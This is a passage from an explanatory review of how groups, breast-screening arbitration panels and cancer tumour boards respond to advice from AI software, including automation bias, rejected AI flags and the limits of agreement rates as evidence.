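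Twenty-two students working alone then saw the chatbot's advice and had two minutes to settle on a final answer. Some groups of four saw the advice and then had two minutes to discuss it. Other groups talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, and then had one minute to reconsider it in light of the advice.

Groups that saw the chatbot's advice first gave the right final answer on 79% of puzzles, groups that talked first on 75%, and individuals on 69%, about the same as the chatbot's score. Groups were also less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one from the chatbot. Groups that talked first were the least likely to do this, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot was right.

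The experiment was tiny, with 46 students and six groups according to the text. But the statistics imply seven groups, three that saw the chatbot's advice first and four that talked first. Seven groups of four plus 22 students working alone would make 50 students, not 46. Neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the chatbot.

The results are also weak evidence on whether a group should talk before it sees the advice. The difference between 79% and 75% is less than one puzzle per group. The groups that talked first began with weaker individual answers (50% correct compared with 58%) and improved slightly more. They also had half as long to consider the advice. Natali and colleagues suggest that talking first may entrench a group's view and make it dismiss the chatbot's advice, but the shorter time could have had the same effect.

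They also conclude that discussion with peers helped performance most, but their own error counts don't support this. In the groups that talked first, the minute of discussion removed 6 errors, and the chatbot's advice and another minute of discussion then removed 13 more.

### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experts at quizbowl, an academic trivia contest. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments. Before each round, each team picked two advisers from a pool of AI systems. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer without help, then saw each adviser's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer.

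The teams were right on 42.8% of these questions before they saw the advice and 81.7% afterwards. An adviser picked at random was right on 59.4%. At least one of the two advisers was right on 77.6%, so the teams did better than they would have by following the better advice every time.

The teams studied by Gor and colleagues rarely gave up a correct answer. When their first answer was right, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer from an adviser. The 1.7% is not directly comparable to the 68% over-reliance of Chiang's groups, because Gor and colleagues counted only correct answers that a team abandoned, whereas Chiang and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction.

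The stricter count leaves out a lot of wrong advice. On about half of the questions, the teams had no answer or little confidence in one, and they then adopted an adviser's answer 96.3% of the time. The adviser was right in 73.4% of these cases, so about 13% of all final answers were wrong answers that an unsure team had taken from an AI system. Taking the advice made sense in a quiz, because guessing would probably have been worse, but a medical panel in the same position could order another test.

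Teams were especially swayed when an adviser agreed with the other adviser or with the team itself. When both advisers gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more often, over 10% of the time. When one adviser repeated a team's own mistake, the team failed to adopt the other adviser's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Individuals also respond to agreement between programs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who predicted strangers' incomes were right about 74% of the time with three AI advisers and 71% with one, while five advisers were not significantly better than one. One participant described changing an answer whenever all three advisers disagreed with it. Different language models often make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

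The quiz teams learned as they played. When their advisers disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They were slower to act against a bad adviser. On another type of question, the AI systems could answer for the team without asking, and the players could silence them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing them, but 73% of the decisions to do so came later than was ideal.

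The experiment didn't test individuals with the same advisers, so it can't show that the teams resisted wrong advice better than their members would have alone. The question writers also tried to write questions on which people and AI systems would have different strengths, so advice probably helped more than it would in ordinary work.

Neither these four experiments nor the study of pilots compares qualified professionals working alone with professionals working in groups while both use the same faulty tool. Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes a study that comes close, in which executives forecast a share price after either consulting ChatGPT or talking with peers. Consulting ChatGPT made them prone to overconfidence, while talking with peers led to a more cautious consensus. The article recommends having a team debate an AI's preliminary assessment,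 but the study did not test that combination.

### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in so many ways that several explanations fit. The table compares them on two features that may matter most.

| Experiment | Did people judge the case before seeing the advice? | Could one person show another the right answer? | Did groups follow wrong advice more or less than individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
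| Skitka | No | Yes, by pointing to a gauge or the map | No significant difference |
| Chiang and colleagues | No | No | More |
| Natali and colleagues | Yes, alone | Usually, by explaining the solution | Less |
| Gor and colleagues | Yes, as a team | Sometimes, by citing a clue in the question | No individuals for comparison |

**Divided responsibility.** People often try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen. In the flight simulation, the pilot and co-pilot could each leave checking the gauges to the other or to the aid.

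The aid itself may have caused some loafing. In Skitka's earlier experiment, all the students flew alone, but those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Someone who has already handed the job to a machine may not do it any more carefully with a partner. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested social loafing directly by having people cross-check an automated system alone or with a partner.

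Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that the main problem was that people did not check the gauges. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges indicated that different engines were failing. They knew how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. The students in the flight simulation also knew that the gauges were always right, so many of those who followed a wrong directive had probably not checked them, and adding a second person does not help if neither checks.

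Divided responsibility explains Chiang's result less well. Each participant saw the same facts on one page and earned a bonus for every correct prediction, and the researchers removed anyone inactive for more than two minutes. Group members gave COMPAS more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did. If they had left the decisions to the program, they might also have given it more of the blame for wrong ones, but they did not.

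**Task difficulty.** Without COMPAS, Chiang's participants predicted reoffending correctly 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A group of such people has little knowledge to share and can reasonably defer to a program that is right 57% of the time. Natali's students knew much more about their task. Before they had any help, they answered 50% to 58% of puzzles correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers.

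However, the difficulty of noticing the events can't explain why the second crew member didn't help. In Skitka's first experiment, students who flew without an aid were watching for the same kinds of event and missed almost none.

**Private judgement.** Natali's students and the quiz teams committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Chiang's participants and Skitka's students did not. People who have already reached their own answer have something to defend, and a group whose members disagree has a reason to examine the tool's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) go further and favour combining independent human and AI judgements over giving people the AI's answer as advice.

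A private first judgement can't be the whole explanation, because the individuals in Natali's experiment made one too and still followed wrong advice more than the groups did. A first judgement may protect people mainly when they have colleagues to compare it with. Nobody has tested this by varying whether both individuals and groups judge before or after seeing the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged defendants' guilt either before or after they saw a wrong assessment from an AI system, but each worked alone.

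**Demonstrable answers.** As with the card puzzle, a student who had solved one of Natali's puzzles could usually show the others that the solution worked, whatever the chatbot recommended. In one quiz match, an adviser gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, but they correctly switched to the other adviser's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question. Nobody in Chiang's chatrooms could prove that a defendant would stay out of trouble for two years, and when neither side can show that it is right, deferring to the tool is a convenient way to end the argument.

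This seems to be the best explanation for the conflict between the puzzle and reoffending experiments, although the two also differ in whether people judged first. The flight experiment shows its limit, because the gauge could prove the aid wrong only if a crew member looked at it. A group seems most likely to catch a tool's mistake when at least one member has examined the evidence and can show the others what it means. If software marks a vessel, two radiologists can follow it through the neighbouring images, and one may be able to show the other that it is a normal loop. If the software instead estimates a patient's risk of a stroke within five years, neither can point to anything on the screen that proves the estimate wrong.

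## What do breast-screening panels do with findings from AI?

Breast-screening panels consist of qualified professionals who settle disputed cases as part of their job, unlike the students in the flight simulator and the online workers in the chatrooms. When only the software flags a case, the panels usually dismiss the finding. They are usually right to, but some of the women they clear have cancer.

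### Where software can enter double reading

Services that have two people read each scan differ on which cases they send to arbitration. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues studied five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). Three arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, and two arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

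Software can replace the second reader, so that the panel settles cases where the person's and the program's results differ. It can serve as an extra reader, and the scans it flags go to the panel along with those flagged by the two people. Or it can sort the scans beforehand to determine how many people read each one, which researchers call triage.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled thirteen studies covering about a million screenings. With software as the second reader, services detected 2% fewer cancers and recalled 12% more women than with ordinary reading, but both differences could be due to chance. With triage, they detected about as many cancers, recalled 11% fewer women and cut the number of initial readings by 44% to 70%. In one German simulation in the review, either the software or a single radiologist could trigger a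 recall, and nobody reviewed the disagreements. The recall rate rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%, and the arrangement found no more cancers than two radiologists had.

Most of the thirteen studies were simulations based on old screening records. When the software's result differed from the first reader's, the researchers typically used the decision that the original arbitrators or second reader had made. Those people had never seen the software's findings, so a simulation of this kind can't show how a panel responds to them.

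### Arbitrating between a person and a program

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of screening the same 45,602 women, using mammograms from two London centres, most of them from 2016. In the human arm, the opinions of the two original readers determined which cases needed arbitration. In the AI arm, a Google program replaced the second reader. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases and agreed on whether to recall each woman.

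The pairs first looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round, and then saw the earlier opinions. In the AI arm, these were the first reader's notes and any boxes the program had drawn around suspicious areas. The program gave no reasons and no score for how suspicious an area was.

Because the mammograms were old, the researchers already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The original screening had found 352 cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which appeared before the next screening, and the next round, three years later, found 235. The table shows the share of each group that the readers flagged and the share that the pairs then recalled. "Before arbitration" counts a woman as recalled if either reader, human or software, flagged her for recall.

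| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the AI arm, arbitration spared nearly 3,900 healthy women a recall. It also cleared 117 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it, about one for every 33 healthy women spared.

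Arbitration removed most of the program's advantage. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 124 of the cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21. Kelly and colleagues had calculated that the same program, as second reader, would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%, but they counted cancers before any arbitration. With real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

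Replacing the second reader therefore did no measurable harm, but it did not lead to earlier diagnosis. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. Both figures look low because the cancers counted include those found only later, up to three years after screening, some of which may not have been visible on the original images.

The program halved the number of initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every proposed recall. One likely reason is that the program, unlike the original second readers, had no access to the first reader's opinion and so disagreed with it more often.

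Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five single readings, but on that assumption the saving works out at about 34% from their own counts. The program also couldn't process 8.7% of the women's images, which would still need two human readers.

### Why the pairs overruled correct recalls

The pairs overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found the other 52.

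Many of these flags were hard to accept. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and the program had not marked that location in 36 of them. If a pair examined the marked spot, found it harmless and cleared the woman, they had judged the mark correctly, even though she had a cancer somewhere else. Further tests might have found that cancer anyway, but the program had given the pair no reason to look for it.

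In another 20 women, the program had marked the cancer but also at least one harmless spot. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another. In the remaining 24, it had marked only the cancer.

Previous mammograms probably also led the pairs to reject some correct flags. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The program did not use these images. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer may also have changed little.

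The pairs judged some of the program's flags better than others. They overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 wrong recalls (74%), but also 80 of its roughly 105 correct flags on cancers that doctors diagnosed later (about 76%). For these cancers, their review did almost nothing to separate correct flags from false ones. They did better on cancers found at the original screening, overruling only 13 of more than 300 correct flags. But that comparison overstates their skill, because the original readers had been able to see those cancers.

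Accepting every flag would have led to many more recalls of women without cancer. If the pairs had accepted all 2,400 recalls that they overruled, they would have recalled about 26 women for each one with cancer. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, one in five had cancer. Some of the extra recalls of women with cancer would still have found nothing, because the cancer was unmarked or not yet detectable.

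The pairs' caution might change with experience. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study, although all had practised on 100 cases with known outcomes. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the program, the second-lowest of five options.

### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

Warren's study shows that panels reject many correct flags from software, but they might reject a colleague's flags just as often. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 2025 paper in *Radiology* in which Karin Dembrower and colleagues compared how panels treat the two kinds of flag. The data came from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI program each assessed the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to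 recall her.

The last column of the table multiplies the two before it, to show how many cancers the discussions found for every 1,000 women flagged.

| Who flagged the woman | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
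| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Among the women it recalled, however, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by one radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues concluded that radiologists rely less on a program than on a colleague, and that this may reduce the benefit of using AI in screening.

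The 22% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it describes only the women whom the panel selected. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, and the panel recalls the 46 who look most suspicious and finds ten cancers, a rate of 22%. That rate would be the same whether the other 954 women had two cancers among them or 50. With two, recalling them all would mean 477 recalls per cancer, and the panel was right to be strict. With 50, it would mean 19 recalls per cancer, and the panel was too strict.

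The panel also has different evidence against the two kinds of flag. When only the AI flags a woman, two radiologists have already seen nothing worrying in her images, but when only one radiologist flags her, one colleague and the AI have cleared her. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that a low recall rate might not reflect mistrust, because the AI may respond to signs less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to count interval cancers among the women the panel cleared, which would show more directly whether the panel dismissed too many of the AI's flags.

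The panel recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists flagged and the AI did not, but only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. The panel seems to have given too much weight to agreement between two radiologists, although recalling so many of these women might be justified if missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

### Software as an extra reader

Two other studies reported what panels did when only software had raised a suspicion. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), added an AI program to routine screening in Aberdeen. The readers completed their ordinary double reading, including any arbitration, without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a woman but the AI recommended recalling her, two or three people looked at her images again.

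This happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Seven of the 11 were invasive. Arbitrators in routine screening had already considered four of the women with cancer and decided not to recall them, so in these cases the reviewers, prompted by the software, corrected an earlier group decision.

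The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of cases, and they recalled fewer than 1% of those women. They recalled almost a third of the women in the few cases that took more than two minutes. Harmless findings may simply be quicker to recognise, so this doesn't show that slower reviews find more cancers. The most common reason for clearing a woman was that her images had not changed since her previous mammogram (54%), followed by signs that the marked area was benign (30%).

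An extra reader adds work. Finding each additional cancer took about 122 reviews, and recalls rose by 11%. To offset this, de Vries and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. This would have cut human readings by up to 31% and still found the 11 additional cancers. But the simulation doesn't show whether first readers would work differently if they knew that often no other person would check the images.

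*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German consensus meeting that reviewed suspicions raised by the AI as well as those raised by the two radiologists. The meeting recalled a much larger share of the women flagged only by the AI than the panels in Sweden and Aberdeen did.

| Study | Share of AI-only flags recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 AI-only flags |
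|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 17.3% | 6.7% | 12 |

The German meeting recalled about four times as large a share of these women but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This suggests that the stricter panels missed few cancers that further tests would have found at the time. The evidence is weak because the studies used different programs and populations and involved few cancers. It is compatible with Warren's result, since many of the cancers that Warren's pairs dismissed were found only years later.

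Of the 115 cancers in the German study, human readers found 13 that the AI missed, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. Finding an additional cancer is more valuable if it would soon have become dangerous.

### Knowing that an opinion came from software

Panels might dismiss software's flags because they distrust software, or because the flags look unconvincing. To separate these explanations, researchers can hide where a flag came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) did this with four radiologists, who each reviewed mammograms of the same 220 women. Each mammogram came with any boxes drawn by a first reader, which was randomly either an AI program or one of five other radiologists.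 The reviewer knew which it was in a random half of the cases. Boxes from the AI and the radiologists looked the same, and the reviewer made the final decision alone.

Reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether the first reader was AI or a colleague, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. Both percentages combine cases read first by AI with cases read first by a colleague, so they don't show that the reviewers became more careful only with AI. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was AI.

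Another analysis did find a difference between the two. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI, mainly because the reviewers corrected more of its false alarms. But the AI also raised more false alarms. Review raised accuracy from 74.0% of breasts to 80.8% when the AI read first, and from 84.5% to 85.0% when radiologists did, so the extra scrutiny made up for much of the AI's lower accuracy but not all of it.

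The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct AI flags, seven when they knew that the AI had read the images first and six when they did not. They dismissed none of their colleagues' correct flags. The AI's flags were probably hard to accept, since most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Distrust of software seems less likely to be the main cause, because hiding the source should then have prevented most of the dismissals. The subtlety of these cancers supports the caveat in the Swedish study that the AI may respond to less obvious signs, although 13 cases are too few to confirm it.

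The experiment differed from real screening in ways that may have affected the reviewers' behaviour. Of the 220 women, 85 had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in a normal screening programme, so a flag was far more likely to be right. The reviewers had no previous mammograms to compare. They also had no colleagues to consult, so the results show how individual professionals respond when told the source of a flag. A panel might respond differently.

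### One reader for most scans

A panel's response to AI matters less if most scans never reach a second person. The Swedish MASAI trial tested such an arrangement, randomly assigning 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI triage. In the AI group, a program scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the radiologists also saw the program's marks on suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group had a single reader.

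The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers during two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result stayed within that limit.

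The trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading, a considerable achievement given that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases".

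Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only 11. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The gain in sensitivity therefore partly reflects earlier detection, whose benefit to the women is still uncertain.

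### Does screening still need a second person?

MASAI is the strongest evidence that a second person doesn't have to read every scan. It is a large randomised trial that followed real patients, whereas Warren's study and the disclosure experiment used old images. But the AI group differed from the other in triage, marks and number of readers, so the trial can't show what would happen if a service removed the second reader and changed nothing else. The examinations with the highest risk score also kept two readers.

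AI seems able to take over much of the second reader's search for overlooked cancers. It doesn't reduce the need for judgement in the same way, because someone has to decide which of its many flags to pursue. In Warren's study, the work of deciding grew by half. Without it, the specificity of the AI arm would have been 88.2% instead of 96.8%, which would mean 86,000 more unnecessary recalls in a programme that screens a million healthy women.

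Relying on one reader is riskiest for cancers that the AI gives a low score. In the German study, which used a version of the same program as MASAI, 13 of the 115 cancers scored below 10. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read those examinations. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that with the AI in place of one of their two readers, screening would have missed about five cancers but found the ten that both readers had missed. This looks better by number, but less so if more of the aggressive cancers are among the five.

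A low score might also make the remaining radiologist less careful. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers, working alone, behaved in ways consistent with automation bias. The researchers were more concerned about cancers that the AI failed to flag than about its false alarms, which readers may dismiss. MASAI did not measure this effect separately, but any such effect was too small to make the whole arrangement clearly worse than double reading.

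*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that will test whether software can replace the second reader. Warren and colleagues studied the same arrangement, but this trial involves women currently attending screening. If its arbitrators respond as the London pairs did, the software could find many more early cancers than a human reader but add few to the number that the service detects.

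## What does software add to cancer treatment meetings?

If a woman recalled from screening turns out to have cancer, her case usually goes to another panel, the multidisciplinary tumour board, which recommends a treatment. Later diagnoses show whether a screening panel was right, but there is no comparable check on whether a tumour board recommended the best treatment. Most studies of software for these boards have therefore measured how often its recommendations match the board's, which is a poor guide to whether either are right.

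### How a tumour board reaches a recommendation

*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) describes the board at a hospital in Van, Turkey. A week before the meeting, the patient's doctor sends the file to every member. At the meeting, radiologists and nuclear-medicine specialists project the scans and interpret them again. The pathologist explains what type of tumour the biopsy contains. The surgeon advises on whether an operation is possible, the medical oncologist on drugs and the radiation oncologist on radiotherapy. The members also consider the patient's general fitness and other illnesses, and discuss the case until they agree.

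Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, timed tumour boards at four regional cancer hospitals. Preparing a case took an average of 21.3 minutes, and deciding it took 15.6. Because each specialist knows things the others don't, a board can suffer from the same unequal sharing of information and deference to seniors as other panels.

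### Do tumour boards help patients?

Across 27 studies that Pillay and colleagues reviewed in 2016, the diagnosis changed after the meeting for 4% to 45% of patients. A change isn't always an improvement, and doctors often revise the board's decisions later. In Ivashchuk and Hovornyan's study, doctors changed the diagnosis within six months for 18% of the patients whom boards had assessed without software, and changed the treatment plan for 25%. Some of these revisions may have corrected mistakes, while others may have followed new test results or a treatment that didn't work. The patients in this study were all 60 or younger, with newly found cancers and no other serious illness, so the rates may differ for typical patients.

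Patients treated by multidisciplinary teams often live longer than other patients, but most of the evidence is observational. Tumor boards, the meetings where these teams discuss cases, are already standard care in many countries, so few hospitals would assign patients to them at random. Researchers instead compare patients whom a board discussed with patients whom it didn't, and these groups may differ from the start.

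Suppose a hospital has 600 fit patients, 80% of whom survive two years, and 400 frail ones, 30% of whom do. Suppose also that the tumor board makes no difference to anyone's survival. If doctors refer 500 of the fit patients and 100 of the frail ones, 72% of the patients the board discusses survive, compared with 43% of the others. The board appears to save lives only because the doctors sent it healthier patients. Patients who die soon after diagnosis, before the board can meet, widen the gap further because they count among those not discussed.

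Selection can also make boards look harmful if doctors refer only their hardest cases. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that patients discussed at poorly organised meetings may do worse than those not discussed by any board. The poor organisation could cause this, but so could the difficulty of the cases referred.

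A Scottish study by Kesson and colleagues (2012) is more convincing because it compared whole areas. Glasgow's death rate from breast cancer was 11% higher than that of neighbouring areas before it introduced multidisciplinary teams for the disease, and 18% lower afterwards. The reform involved more than meetings, however, so the meetings may explain only part of the improvement.

### Watson for Oncology in Bengaluru

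Watson for Oncology, which IBM no longer sells, was the best-known early attempt to give tumour boards treatment advice from software. Of the 59 studies in Wu's review, 26 tested it. It used American guidelines, published research and the expertise of a New York cancer hospital to sort treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

One early user of IBM's Watson for Oncology was a hospital in Bengaluru, India, whose board of 12 to 15 oncologists met weekly, according to ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendation* (2016). In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues report how this board used Watson between 2016 and 2018 for patients with breast, lung and bowel cancer. The board made its decision, looked at Watson's recommendation and the evidence for it, and then reconsidered.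 It changed its decision in 136 of the 1,000 cases (13.6%). The members attributed these changes to what Watson had shown them: recent evidence for a newer treatment (55%), a better option for the particular patient (30%), and new insights from genetic and clinical data (15%).

Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but they report no independent judgement of whether the new plans were better. A second look without Watson might also have changed some decisions.

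They also report that Watson and the board agreed in 92% of cases, but do not say whether they counted this before or after the board changed its decisions. If they counted afterwards, and every change turned a disagreement into an agreement, the two originally agreed in only about 78% of cases. If they counted beforehand, the board disagreed with Watson in about 80 cases but changed 136 decisions, so at least 56 changes came in cases where the two already agreed. That is possible because Watson often listed several acceptable treatments.

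In an earlier study of 638 breast cancer patients at the same hospital, Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the board's original decisions, some of them up to three years old. The Hospitalist reports that the board then reviewed the disagreements without knowing which recommendations were Watson's, and agreement rose to 93%. Some of the increase probably came from advances in treatment since the original decisions. But agreement could only rise, because the board didn't review the cases where it had already agreed with Watson. If it had changed its mind on 10% of those 466 cases, there would have been about 47 new disagreements.

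### Newer software

Three reviews from 2026 cover both older programs and the language models that have largely replaced them. Wu and colleagues found that the software's agreement with boards or guidelines ranged from 23.2% to 99% across 59 studies with 23,158 patients. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 studies of language models. Agreement reached 94% in routine breast cancer but was much lower for rare cancers such as sarcoma. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, describe a study of 1,423 bowel cancer cases in which three models agreed with the board 62.5% to 65.4% of the time. They conclude that the evidence does not yet show that AI improves boards' decisions or patients' outcomes.

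Many of the studies were also weak. Raters were unaware of which recommendation came from the software in only 8 of the 31 studies Konzmann reviewed, and only 4 systematically separated minor disagreements from serious ones, so a slightly different dose could count the same as an unnecessary operation. Another review, *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, reports occasional life-threatening recommendations. Most of the models tested are now well behind the best available, so their errors are a poor guide to what current software would do.

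A lung cancer study shows how much the result depends on the information the software receives. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Thoracic Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, Zabaleta, Aguinagalde and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the written summaries of 52 patients and the Spanish treatment guidelines, and had it choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, both chemotherapy and radiotherapy, or follow-up.

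Nineteen of the summaries left out the tumour's stage, which describes its size and spread. The board had discussed the stage at the meeting, but nobody had written it down. The model chose the same option as the board in 63% of cases with the original summaries, and in 75% after the researchers added the missing stages. About a third of the disagreements had therefore come from the missing stages, and the hospital now records the stage for every patient.

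Other disagreements remained even when the researchers repeated the question. For two patients, the model recommended surgery and the board chose radiotherapy. One was tired of tests and wanted little more done, and the other was 82 and had poor lung function. In a third case, the board had judged one of two spots in the lung harmless, but the summary didn't make this clear, and the model again recommended surgery.

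Only a few studies have given tumor boards a language model's advice. Nikitaras and colleagues describe one in which the advice led boards to refine 10.3% of their recommendations and replace 3.4%. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board decided 17 cases before seeing the advice of two models. The board then substantially improved one plan, because one model's advice included a follow-up examination that the patient still needed.

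Ivashchuk and Hovornyan report larger benefits. Within six months, doctors changed the treatment plans of 15.5% of patients whose board had used AI, compared with 25.1% when the board worked alone and 22.8% when the AI worked alone. But whenever the board and the AI disagreed, the board discussed the case again, so the extra discussion may have helped as much as the software. The abstract also doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

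### Why agreement is a poor measure

The rate at which a program and a board agree does not show which is right more often. Suppose they agree on 76 of 100 cases, and 70 of their shared recommendations are right. If the board is also right in all 24 disputes, it is right on 94 cases and the program on 70, and the figures are reversed if the program is right in all 24. Many of the disputed treatments could also be equally good. In one study of bowel cancer that Nikitaras and colleagues describe, both recommendations followed the German guideline in 70% of partial disagreements.

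Agreement also depends on which board the researchers choose. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations* reports how cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland would treat the same invented patient after surgery for colon cancer. A third preferred no chemotherapy, 28% a single type of drug and 39% a combination, so no recommendation could have matched more than 39% of the centres.

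Insurance coverage can also affect how often software agrees with doctors. At a hospital in South Korea, Watson's agreement with the board on advanced bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurance began to cover newer drugs. The doctors had started using these drugs, but Watson still recommended the older treatment.

A program can often agree with a tumor board without considering the patient. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, language models agreed with the board in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of its 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with it in 72% of cases.

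Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. In Dogan's study, the board and ChatGPT made the same choice for 84 of 100 patients. If each had chosen independently at its usual rates, they would have agreed on about 32. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.76. Dogan and colleagues report this as "76.4%" agreement, which understates how often the two agreed. Liu, Wang and He repeat the figure as an agreement rate in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (2026), although they rightly warn that agreement doesn't show that a recommendation is correct.

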